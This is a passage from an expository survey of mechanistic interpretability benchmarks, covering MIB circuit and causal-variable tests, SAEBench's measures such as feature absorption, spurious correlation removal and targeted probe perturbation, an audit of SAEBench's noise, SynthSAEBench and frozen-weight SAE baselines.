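The ensemble raised CPR substantially on IOI but hardly at all on MCQA, and the team reported results only for the two smallest models. Filtering also helped on IOI in the largest model, Llama-3.1, where CPR rose from 2.08 to 2.39. On MCQA, though, it made the match to the full Llama-3.1 model much worse, raising CMD from 0.14 to 0.45. Brunello and colleagues, the third team, scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Their CPR on IOI was 2.24 in GPT-2 but only 0.35 in Qwen-2.5. Arad and colleagues conclude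 that no method is a clear winner and that the best one depends on the metric.

The comparison with the baselines may be slightly uneven. Arad and colleagues say all these results come from the private test set, but their baseline CPR figures are identical to the ones Edin and colleagues give for the public test set.

The CMD scores also leave little room for improvement on the easier tasks. Plain EAP already scores 0.01 on both IOI and arithmetic in Llama-3.1. On the harder part of ARC, the scores are worse and the methods rank differently. Plain EAP scores 0.18, and the two versions of EAP-IG score 0.22 and 0.37.

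In 2026, researchers reported better results with other methods than with MIB's original baselines. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, which blocks some of the gradients that EAP-IG would use. In Llama-3.1, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that a single untuned run of their method, JuntaLearner, had a better CMD than the published circuits of Matryoshka Attribution, a recent competing method. They used the public test set, as Edin and colleagues did for GIM, so neither result comes from hidden test data.

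### What a faithful circuit proves

Faithfulness depends on the counterfactual prompt. The components that detect that a name should come next have nearly the same activations on the apple sentence and its partner. Replacing one set of activations with the other has almost no effect, so these components get low scores and are left out of the circuit. The circuit then explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it produces a name at all. The measure also compares only two answers, so a circuit could match the full model's preference for "Mary" over "John" exactly even if its top prediction were "the".

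Averaging can also hide differences between prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a version of the formula that averages the outputs over all prompts before dividing. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the other half could therefore score a perfect 1.

The choice of ablation also affects the results. Instead of a counterfactual value, a researcher can give a component its average value over many prompts. When EAP ranked edges this way, its CMD on IOI in GPT-2 rose from 0.03 to 0.29, which means the circuits were much less faithful. Part of that gap comes from the test, since MIB always evaluates with counterfactual values and so favours rankings that use them too. InterpBench, where the circuit is known, offers a partial check by scoring how well a ranking separates the circuit's edges from the rest, with chance at about 0.5. EAP scored 0.78 with averages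 and 0.73 with counterfactuals. Averages were therefore no worse for finding the true circuit there, though the difference is small and the result comes from a different model.

This check is also the best evidence against general scepticism about these methods. On InterpBench, every version of EAP scored between 0.71 and 0.81, while a random ranking scored 0.44, so the methods do recover some real structure. They also make a fair number of mistakes, even though the model is small and researchers built it to have a clear answer.

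A model can also have more than one faithful circuit for the same task. If two separate routes each produce the right answer on their own, a circuit made of either route has a faithfulness of 1.

Language models do contain such backups. GPT-2 has attention heads that copy the right name to the output in IOI sentences, and other heads that take over when a researcher disables the first group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell when they patched each group. The effect was 0.74 for the backups but only 0.14 for the primary heads, because the backups made up for the loss. When they also held downstream components at their original values to stop them from compensating, the primary heads had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

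Their proposal is to test necessity as well. They remove the circuit, leave the rest of the model running, and compute

Kill(C) = [m(N) − m(N without C)] / [m(N) − m(∅)].

If two routes are each sufficient for a task, either one alone has a faithfulness of 1 but a kill score of 0, because the model can still use the other. Only the two together have a kill score of 1. A high kill score could still come from damage to components that the model uses for everything, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues also remove the circuit while the model does other tasks and subtract the average harm to those tasks. JuntaLearner does better than the attribution methods on both measures. But it usually trains on a quantity very close to the top line of the kill formula, which partly explains its lead on the kill score. Multi-task DAS had a similar advantage on RAVEL, because its training objective was close to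 the RAVEL score.

Even a circuit that is faithful, necessary and specific shows only which parts of a model do a task, not what each part does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB and similar benchmarks test whether a method can locate a circuit, while human analysts still mostly have to work out what its parts do. The paper proposes a benchmark for explaining the parts, built on InterpBench.

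### Finding a variable inside an activation

The second track starts from a guess about what the parts do. The researcher writes this guess down as a causal model, a short description of the steps the network might follow. For addition, the steps could be to add the units, carry a 1 if the result is 10 or more, then add the tens and the carry. The method then has to find the part of the network that represents the carry.

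An entry has three parts: a location, meaning a layer and a token; a featuriser F, which is a reversible function that rewrites the activation there as a new list of numbers; and a choice of which numbers in that list hold the variable. F changes nothing for raw neurons and is a rotation for distributed alignment search (DAS).

The evaluators then run an interchange intervention on the chosen numbers, as in RAVEL. They make the same swap in the causal model and compare its answer with the network's. For example, the base might be 13 + 25 and the source 17 + 25. Only the source has a carry, because 7 + 5 is 12. With the source's carry, the causal model's answer to 13 + 25 changes from 38 to 48. If the network also answers 48, it agrees with the causal model on this pair. The entry's score is the percentage of such pairs on which they agree.

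MCQA has two variables, the position of the right option and the letter attached to it. Suppose the right answer is the fourth option, D, in the base prompt, and the second of four options labelled P, Q, R and S in the source prompt. Replacing the base prompt's position with the source's should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base prompt, while replacing the letter should make it answer Q. A method that does not separate the two variables will get one of these answers wrong.

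The table shows accuracy at the best layer, in per cent.

| Method | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 | Position, Gemma-2 | Position, Llama-3.1 | Letter, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole activation | 35 | 45 | 77 | 68 | 100 |
| SAE latents, trained mask | 44 | 55 | 65 | 65 | 99 |
| Raw neurons, trained mask | 43 | 58 | 84 | 73 | 100 |
| DAS | 35 | 65 | 93 | 91 | 100 |

DAS leads clearly on position in both models and on the carry in Llama-3.1, which fits its lead on RAVEL. The exception is the carry in Gemma-2, where DAS did no better than copying the whole activation. The last column barely helps in comparing methods, because at some layer the activation holds the answer and little else, so copying all of it works perfectly. The letter scores do differ when averaged over layers, at 94 for DAS and 77 for copying the whole activation.

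SAE latents beat raw neurons only on the carry variable in Gemma-2, by one point. On the position variable in the same model, they scored 19 points lower than neurons. Mueller and colleagues concluded that SAE features are no better than raw neurons. As with RAVEL, this result applies only to variables that someone named beforehand.

A low score may mean that the method missed the variable or that the network doesn't use it. In separate work in 2025, Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. If they are right, 65% on the carry variable may be close to the best any valid method could do, and a perfect score would be suspicious.

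That suspicion applies most to the non-linear extensions of DAS that did so well on RAVEL. They came from Hirlimann and colleagues, the only team to enter this track in the shared task. One version passes the features through a small neural network during training, and the other uses only a simple curved function.

The scores give some reason to think that invented variables were not the main source of the gains. The version with the extra network has much more freedom than the simple one but did no better on RAVEL. On the carry in Llama-3.1, the simple version scored 65, the same as DAS, whereas a method that could impose any variable should have improved there too. A direct check would be to train the same featurisers on a variable that plays no part in the task, such as whether the first number in a sum is prime. If swapping that variable changed the model's answers on new sums just as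 reliably, the high scores would be weak evidence of how the model works.

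## What does SAEBench measure?

*SAEBench*, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released in full in 2025, scores each sparse autoencoder (SAE) on eight measures, so that researchers can tell whether a new design is better than an old one. It mainly compares SAEs with each other, whereas RAVEL and MIB test them alongside other methods, on facts and variables that researchers named beforehand.

### The trouble with reconstruction and sparsity

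Most earlier papers judged a new SAE design by the two quantities that SAE training optimises, reconstruction and sparsity. Researchers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on a token. A design counted as an improvement if it rebuilt activations more accurately at the same L0.

An SAE can be sparse and reconstruct activations well without its latents meaning anything. *SAEBench* describes the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited latents, which could have one for every activation the model ever produces. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with an L0 of 1, but its latents would only be a list of activations.

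Sparsity also distorts the latents of realistic SAEs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes how a latent for punctuation can split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. Independent concepts can also merge, so that "red" and "triangle" become a single latent for red triangles. Both changes let the SAE represent a token with fewer active latents, so they can improve its scores on the older measures.

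### Reconstruction, sparse probing and automated interpretation

*SAEBench* keeps the older measures as a starting point. To score reconstruction, researchers replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions while the model predicts the next token of ordinary web text. They then compute

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀),

where H is the model's usual prediction error, H* is its error with the reconstructions, and H₀ is its error with the activations set to zero. If these errors were 2.5, 2.9 and 10.5, the score would be 0.95. A high score means that the reconstruction keeps most of what the model needs to predict text, but it reveals nothing about any individual latent.

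Sparse probing tests whether an SAE has a latent for a concept that people can label. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as whether a biography describes a nurse or whether a review is positive. For each task, researchers average every latent's activity over each text and pick the latent whose average differs most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They fit a simple classifier to that latent on 4,000 texts and measure its accuracy on 1,000 others. They repeat the test with two and five latents.

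High accuracy with one latent is meant to show that the SAE has isolated the concept without using labels in training. In Gemma-2-2B, SAEs did clearly better than single entries of the raw activation, which scored 0.65. But different SAEs scored within a narrow range, so the test did little to distinguish between them.

The suite's maintainers later added a larger version, sae-probes, based on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in which Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple baselines could match SAEs. Chanin reports that sae-probes uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes each classifier by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting it on part of the data and testing it on the rest.

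Automated interpretation tests whether a short description of a latent is enough to predict when it is active. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads passages that activate the latent and describes what they have in common. Using only this description, it then predicts which of 14 other passages activate the latent. Four do, and the other ten are random. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents.

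Even a judge that always answered "no" would score 71% if the latent was inactive on all ten random passages. A good description doesn't show that the model learned the concept, because SAEs trained on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights scored only slightly lower than SAEs trained on the real model.

### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered a fault that is easy to miss with this kind of inspection, which they described in *A is for Absorption*. They studied an SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma models. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S, but on "short" it was inactive and a latent for forms of the word "short" was active instead.

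To find which latent carried the first-letter information, they had the model name the first letter of "short" and switched off latents one at a time. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from this latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent had absorbed the first-letter information that the general "starts with S" latent was expected to carry.

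Sparsity explains why this happens. Suppose the activation for "short" is s + w, where s and w are perpendicular unit vectors, s for "starts with S" and w for the rest of the word's meaning. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both latents at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is proportional to 2. If the second latent has the direction (s + w)/√2 instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone at strength √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is still perfect and L0 falls from 2 to 1, so training favours a first latent that means "starts with S, except for 'short'".

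Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, several hundred of them. Absorption would be a serious problem for anyone monitoring a latent for deceptive behaviour, because the latent could stay inactive in arbitrary cases.

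*SAEBench* measures absorption with first letters, since the right answer is known for every word. For each letter, researchers train a probe on the model's activations to find the letter's direction. They then find the SAE's main latents for the letter, allowing for harmless splits, such as separate latents for capital and lower-case L. For each test word that the probe classifies correctly, they measure how much of the letter's direction comes from the main latents (M) and how much from the other latents that point partly the same way (A). If the main latents supply less than the full amount in the activation, the word's score is

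absorption = A / (A + M),

and otherwise it is 0. A word with M = 3 and A = 1 would score 0.25, while "short", with M = 0, would score 1. The benchmark averages these scores over words and subtracts the result from 1, so that higher is better.

The 2024 version of the measure was stricter, counting a case only if the main latents were inactive and switching off one other latent had a dominant effect. It therefore missed partial absorption, and it didn't work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model had moved the information about the letter to a later token. The newer version works at every layer, but its published settings include all other latents that overlap positively with the letter's direction, and some of that overlap may be unrelated to absorption. Both versions test only spelling, which may not be typical of the concepts auditors care about.

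### Removing or changing one concept

The unlearning evaluation tests whether researchers can use an SAE to suppress dangerous knowledge. They select 10 or 20 latents that are active on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia articles. Whenever one of these latents is active, they replace its value with a large negative number. The model then answers multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and about unrelated subjects, such as geography and US history. The researchers try 16 combinations of settings, keep those that leave accuracy on the unrelated subjects above 99%, and report the lowest biology accuracy among those.

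A large fall is meant to show that a few latents contain the dangerous knowledge and little else. It could also mean that the negative values disrupt the model whenever it reads about biology, without removing what it knows. The test covers only one topic because Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one existing set of unlearning questions.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether an SAE separates two concepts that occur together in the data. It is based on SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects a classifier's latents and switches off the irrelevant ones. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) automated the procedure in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*.

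One example uses short biographies of professors and nurses. The researchers train a classifier to predict profession from a biased set, in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. Gender predicts the label as well as profession does, so the classifier learns a mixture of the two. They then test it on a balanced set, which also includes female professors and male nurses. If it gets 70% of the professions right, while a classifier trained directly on profession gets 95%, the bias has lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points.

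Next, they train a second probe to recognise gender and rank the SAE's latents by

(d · P) × (average activity on one gender − average activity on the other),

where d is the latent's direction and P is the gender probe's direction. A latent ranks high if it points along the gender direction and is much more active for one gender than the other. The researchers set the top 20 latents to zero and run the biased classifier again. If its accuracy on the balanced set rises to 85%, the score is

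SCR = (0.85 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.6,

so switching off the gender latents has recovered 60% of the lost accuracy.

An SAE that spreads gender over hundreds of latents would score lower, because most of the bias would remain after the top 20 were switched off. An SAE with a latent for "female nurse" would also score lower, because switching it off would remove information about the profession too. The benchmark uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews. For the product categories, the misleading signal is whether the review is positive. Real scores are often well below 0.6. Chanin obtained an average of 0.17 for a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents after switching off ten of them, and 0.35 after switching off 500.

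Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to data without a misleading correlation. Researchers train a separate probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. They find the latents that contribute most to one probe, set them to zero and measure how far the accuracy of every probe falls:

TPP = average fall for the targeted class − average fall for the other classes.

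If switching off the dentist latents cost the dentist probe 30 points and the other probes 4 points on average, the result for that class would be 0.26. A high score is meant to show that different classes use different latents. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would give a good SAE a negative score.)

SCR and TPP set latents to zero because this is a harder test than steering. Setting latents to zero removes a concept only if the researcher has found nearly all the latents that carry it. Steering can change a model's output by pushing a few latents to extreme values, even if many others carry the same concept.

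Both measures use only probes, whereas the adapted RAVEL test evaluates the model's own answers. It covers cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes for each. For comparison, the researchers combined its trained mask with multi-task DAS, which had the highest score on the original benchmark. The combination scored 0.87, while the Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin tested averaged 0.71.

### Comparing more than 200 SAEs

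*SAEBench* trained over 200 SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and of the much smaller Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. The SAEs cover seven designs, three sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and target L0 values from 20 to 640.

The oldest design, the ReLU SAE, uses the sparsity penalty from the classic training objective. Instead of using a penalty, TopK SAEs keep only the K most active latents for each token. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activity threshold for each latent. Gated SAEs change the structure of the network, and P-annealing SAEs change the form of the penalty.

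The seventh design is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues developed it to reduce absorption and splitting. Training minimises the sum of several reconstruction errors,

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. In the largest SAEs, m takes the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Suppose that the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later. If the first latent were inactive on "short", the reconstruction from the first 2,048 latents would lack the S direction, and its error would rise. Training therefore pushes the general latent to stay active.

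The table compares Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, using figures from Bussmann and colleagues.

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in activations explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 1 | 3 |

The wider comparison gave similar results. Among the largest SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, with L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs led on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. The paper also lists them as best on sparse probing, though the team called them "near best" in its release notes. They ranked only fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered when L0 was below 100.

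This lead often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and on SCR it did not appear in Pythia-160M. The team suggests that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less robustly. Matryoshka SAEs also took about 50% longer to train than standard ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the nested design doesn't ensure that separate training runs find the same useful latents. *Tree SAE* (2026) again uses the first-letter task to measure absorption in a newer design.

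The best size and sparsity also depended on the measure. Larger SAEs generally did better on loss recovered and automated interpretation, but most designs got worse on absorption and SCR as they grew. Matryoshka SAEs, by contrast, generally improved on SCR with size and got only slightly worse on absorption. Having fewer active latents often helped automated interpretation, while having more helped reconstruction, RAVEL, TPP and absorption. SCR and TPP work in much the same way, but SCR scores were usually best at moderate values of L0 and TPP scores at values above 400. SAEBench recommends an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, and argues against combining the measures into one score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

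A single measure can also mislead. In the first release, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs appeared to have less absorption than newer designs. After the team improved the SAEs' training, the ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. The team believes the earlier ReLU SAEs had looked good because many of their latents were dead, meaning they were never active.

### Does better reconstruction mean a better SAE?

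*SAEBench* concludes that gains in reconstruction and sparsity do not reliably improve practical performance. The Matryoshka results are the main evidence, but the rankings of other designs also changed with the metric. For example, P-annealing SAEs consistently beat Gated SAEs on absorption but did worse on loss recovered.

Reconstruction was still somewhat informative, since ReLU SAEs had the worst loss recovered and also came last on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. The team therefore treats good reconstruction at a given sparsity as necessary but not sufficient. The team often found it hard to distinguish TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-annealing SAEs on the other measures, though researchers had designed these architectures mainly to improve reconstruction.

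"Practical performance" overstates what these measures test. The paper describes sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic, and reports that other methods beat SAEs on several tasks. The results support the narrower claim that ranking SAEs by reconstruction can give a different order from ranking them by how well they isolate labelled concepts.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also found the same gap between reconstruction and latent quality in synthetic data. One design, the matching pursuit SAE, improved its reconstruction by exploiting noise from overlapping features, without learning the true features.

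## Do SAE benchmark scores track real quality?

Researchers use SAEBench to choose between SAE designs, and they build new designs on earlier winners, so unreliable scores can misdirect their work. Chanin, who helped build the suite, published an audit of it in May 2026. He examined six measures: the original sparse probing test, the larger sae-probes version, automated interpretation, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). He concluded that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP, and that the other four are noisier than researchers assume.

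### Running the same test twice

The measures involve random choices, such as which latents to describe, and a number called a seed sets those choices. Chanin ran each measure with five seeds on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents, so any spread in the scores came from the measures.

He turns this spread into a minimum reliable difference, the smallest gap between two SAEs that a researcher can trust after testing each of them once. If s is the standard deviation over the five runs, the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. For 95% confidence, statisticians would normally multiply this by 1.96. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so the right multiplier is larger, at 2.78:

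minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s.

For SCR with 500 latents switched off, s was 0.022, so the threshold is 3.93 × 0.022 ≈ 0.086. If one SAE scored 0.35 and another 0.42, the gap of 0.07 could be noise. On sae-probes with five latents, a gap of 0.01 would be enough to tell two SAEs apart.

| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
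| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

TPP does even worse with ten latents, the setting Chanin treats as standard. Its average score there was 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.010, so the minimum reliable difference is larger than the average score.

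Repeating the test helps, because averaging five runs for each SAE cuts the multiplier from 3.93 to about 1.46 by the paper's formula. The appendix gives 1.0, which doesn't follow from the formula. The noise depends on the SAE. For SCR with 500 latents, s was 0.007 on an SAE for Llama-3.1 8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2 Small, so a threshold from one SAE may not work for another.

These thresholds cover only the noise in testing. Retraining the same design from a new random start adds more noise. For example, the Gemma-2-2B SAEs that averaged 0.717 on RAVEL had a standard deviation of 0.009 between training runs, compared with 0.001 between repeated tests here.

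### Scores during training

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them repeatedly during training. Most scores rose, but SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were switched off. With ten latents switched off, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, but TPP rose slightly for all four SAEs. The audit's general claim that TPP gets worse with training is therefore true only with 50 or more latents switched off.

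A falling score doesn't prove that a measure is wrong. SAE training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and sparsity encourages absorption, so some latents might really become worse at isolating concepts as training continues. Researchers need SAEs of known quality to rule this out.

The audit also tested whether the measures can tell similar SAEs apart, which researchers need them to do when adjusting a design. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used. He trained each version from three seeds and recorded 34 scores at nine points in each run. He then split the variation in each score into differences between versions, differences between seeds, and changes from one checkpoint to the next.

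The choice of version explained more than 20% of the variation in only 7 of the 34 scores. A score that was pure noise would exceed 20% less than once in a thousand tries. Four of the seven are basic measures of reconstruction and of how many latents are ever active. The other three are sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL. For these three, the version explained only 25 to 27% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation is real improvement during training, so these percentages slightly understate what the measures can detect.

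On nine of the 34 scores, each training seed produced a different winner. If the winners were random, we would expect this on about 38% of the scores, or about 13 of the 34, so nine is no more than chance would produce. But a researcher who trained each version only once would have seen an apparent winner on all nine.

Chanin also checked whether the measures ranked SAEs in the same order, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.44 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. SAEBench can therefore help distinguish very different designs, but is of little use for judging small adjustments. The audit leaves out absorption, on which Matryoshka SAEs had a large lead, because that measure covers one fault rather than overall quality.

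### Synthetic data with known features

A measure can give steady results and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, the collection of artificial activations that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026. It has 16,384 features, each a random direction dᵢ in a space of 768 dimensions. Every activation is a sum

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b,

where cᵢ is the strength of feature i and b is a constant vector. Most of the strengths are zero, and about 34 features are active at a time. There are far more directions than dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular and they interfere with each other slightly. Many researchers think that concepts in language models overlap in the same way.

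Real concepts also depend on each other. A golden retriever is a dog, and a dog is an animal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso imitate this by arranging 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A feature can be active only when its parent is active, and two features with the same parent are never active together. They also add random correlations, so some features tend to occur together.

The recommended SAE for this data has 4,096 latents, too few for every feature to have its own. This is deliberate, because researchers expect real models to have more concepts than an SAE has latents.

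Two scores compare an SAE with the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. An algorithm pairs each latent with a different feature so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, and then

MCC = average of |wⱼ · dᵢ| over the pairs,

where wⱼ is the latent's direction, scaled to length 1. A perfect SAE has an MCC of 1.

The F1 score tests whether each latent is active at the right times. Suppose that a feature is present in 120 activations, and that its latent is active on 100, of which 80 really contain the feature. The latent's precision p is 80/100 = 0.8, its recall r is 80/120 ≈ 0.67, and

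F1 = 2pr / (p + r) ≈ 0.73.

Raising L0 tends to lower F1 while leaving MCC high, because a latent that is active too often may still point in the right direction.

SynthSAEBench assumes that a model's concepts are fixed directions and that its activations are sums of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to choose the number of features, the strength of their correlations and the depth of their hierarchies, because nobody knows these values for a real model. They describe the benchmark as a minimum test, because a design that fails when the assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to work on a real model.

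That argument works better for judging SAEs than for judging measures, because a measure could fail on artificial data and still work on real text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their data is realistic because it reproduces known results, such as the strong latents and weak reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs. But some of those results come from SAEBench, so using the data to check SAEBench is partly circular.

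### How a perfect SAE scored

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, covering five designs at seven levels of L0. He also built a perfect SAE, whose latents matched the first 4,096 features exactly. He then wrote artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. He couldn't do the same for automated interpretation, which needs real text, or for RAVEL, which needs a model that answers questions, so the audit doesn't check either against known features.

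Sparse probing tracked MCC reasonably well, with a rank correlation between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks involving at least one of the first 4,096 features. But it distinguished poorly between good SAEs and better ones. Probes using 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy for nearly every trained SAE, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

On SCR with ten latents, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. This may be because a perfect SAE has only one latent per feature. The unwanted concept in these tasks consisted of one or two features, so switching off ten latents would remove at least eight unrelated ones. An SAE that spread the concept over ten latents might lose less unrelated information.

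The table shows how SCR and TPP correlated with MCC across the 35 trained SAEs. "Rare features" are those outside the first 4,096.

| Measure | 10 latents off | 100 latents off | 500 latents off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

With 500 latents turned off, better SAEs got worse SCR scores, so the fall in scores during training was probably due to a fault in the measure. With ten latents turned off, the correlation between SCR score and SAE quality was 0.65, even though the perfect SAE scored poorly. But the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often the features occurred or how much their strengths varied, though he had only five trained SAEs for each version.

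The evidence on TPP is less consistent than the audit suggests. With 500 latents turned off, TPP fell during training on Gemma-2-2B but correlated fairly strongly with MCC on the synthetic data. However, the correlation was even stronger for rare features, which the SAEs had too few latents to track, and in a valid measure an SAE's score shouldn't depend on features it doesn't represent.

Another of Chanin's experiments is a reason not to drop SCR and TPP without a replacement. He took a real Gemma Scope SAE and shuffled the directions of its latents, so that each latent was active at the usual times but had the wrong direction. Sparse probing fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, and sae-probes and automated interpretation didn't change, because all three use only the latents' activity. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, SCR from 0.208 to about zero, and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004. Without SCR and TPP,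 RAVEL would be the only one of the six benchmarks that detects wrong directions, and steering a model with an SAE requires correct ones.

The audit's training comparisons were limited to Gemma-2-2B, with one training run for each of the four very different SAEs and three for each of the similar ones. Chanin also co-wrote both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench. He had little to gain from discrediting a suite he helped build, but the case against SCR and TPP depends partly on his choices about what realistic data looks like. A separate team could check this case using a different synthetic model.

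### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an SAE needs meaningful latents to score well. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside three handicapped versions. In the frozen-decoder version, each latent's direction stays at a random value, and training determines only when the latent is active. In the frozen-encoder version, random weights decide which activations a latent responds to, while training sets its threshold and direction. In the soft-frozen version, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

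The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretation, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Some latents in the handicapped SAEs had convincing descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

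Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline matches them on every measure. The frozen decoder came closest on probing and the soft-frozen decoder on RAVEL, and the paper's headline figures use the best baseline for each. Fully random directions lowered the RAVEL score from 0.72 to 0.55. In the paper's own tests, across two SAE designs and three layers in two models, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

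The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds, since its latents could carry a good deal of learned meaning. A direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point still has a perpendicular part of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, which training can turn towards a concept. Its cosine with that concept could then be about 0.6, while two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The paper infers that these SAEs can't have learned the concepts' directions, because it calculates that a given concept has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any random starting direction, but that calculation doesn't rule out partial alignment.

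RAVEL provides little evidence at the other two layers. Fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, hardly more than an intervention that changed nothing, so a baseline could match them without doing much.

The experiment shows that high scores on these measures are weak evidence that an SAE's latents match the model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train frozen versions of it. The difference in scores would then be the evidence of learning.

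They also tested ordinary SAEs on their own synthetic data, which had 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions. This is a hard case because the feature directions overlap heavily. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and L0. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the features the SAEs found in this second test were common ones.

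The same team tried its four designs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka SAEs came last at recovering features, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found them best among the designs they tested. The teams used different training settings and similarity measures, so rankings can depend on the set-up even on a benchmark with known true features.

### Do SAEs beat simpler methods?

For practical tasks, researchers care less about whether an SAE's latents are real than about whether the SAE outperforms a method that needs less compute. For classifying text, the obvious alternative is a linear probe trained on the raw activations with logistic regression. An SAE might do better when good training data is scarce, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents has fewer misleading patterns to pick up.

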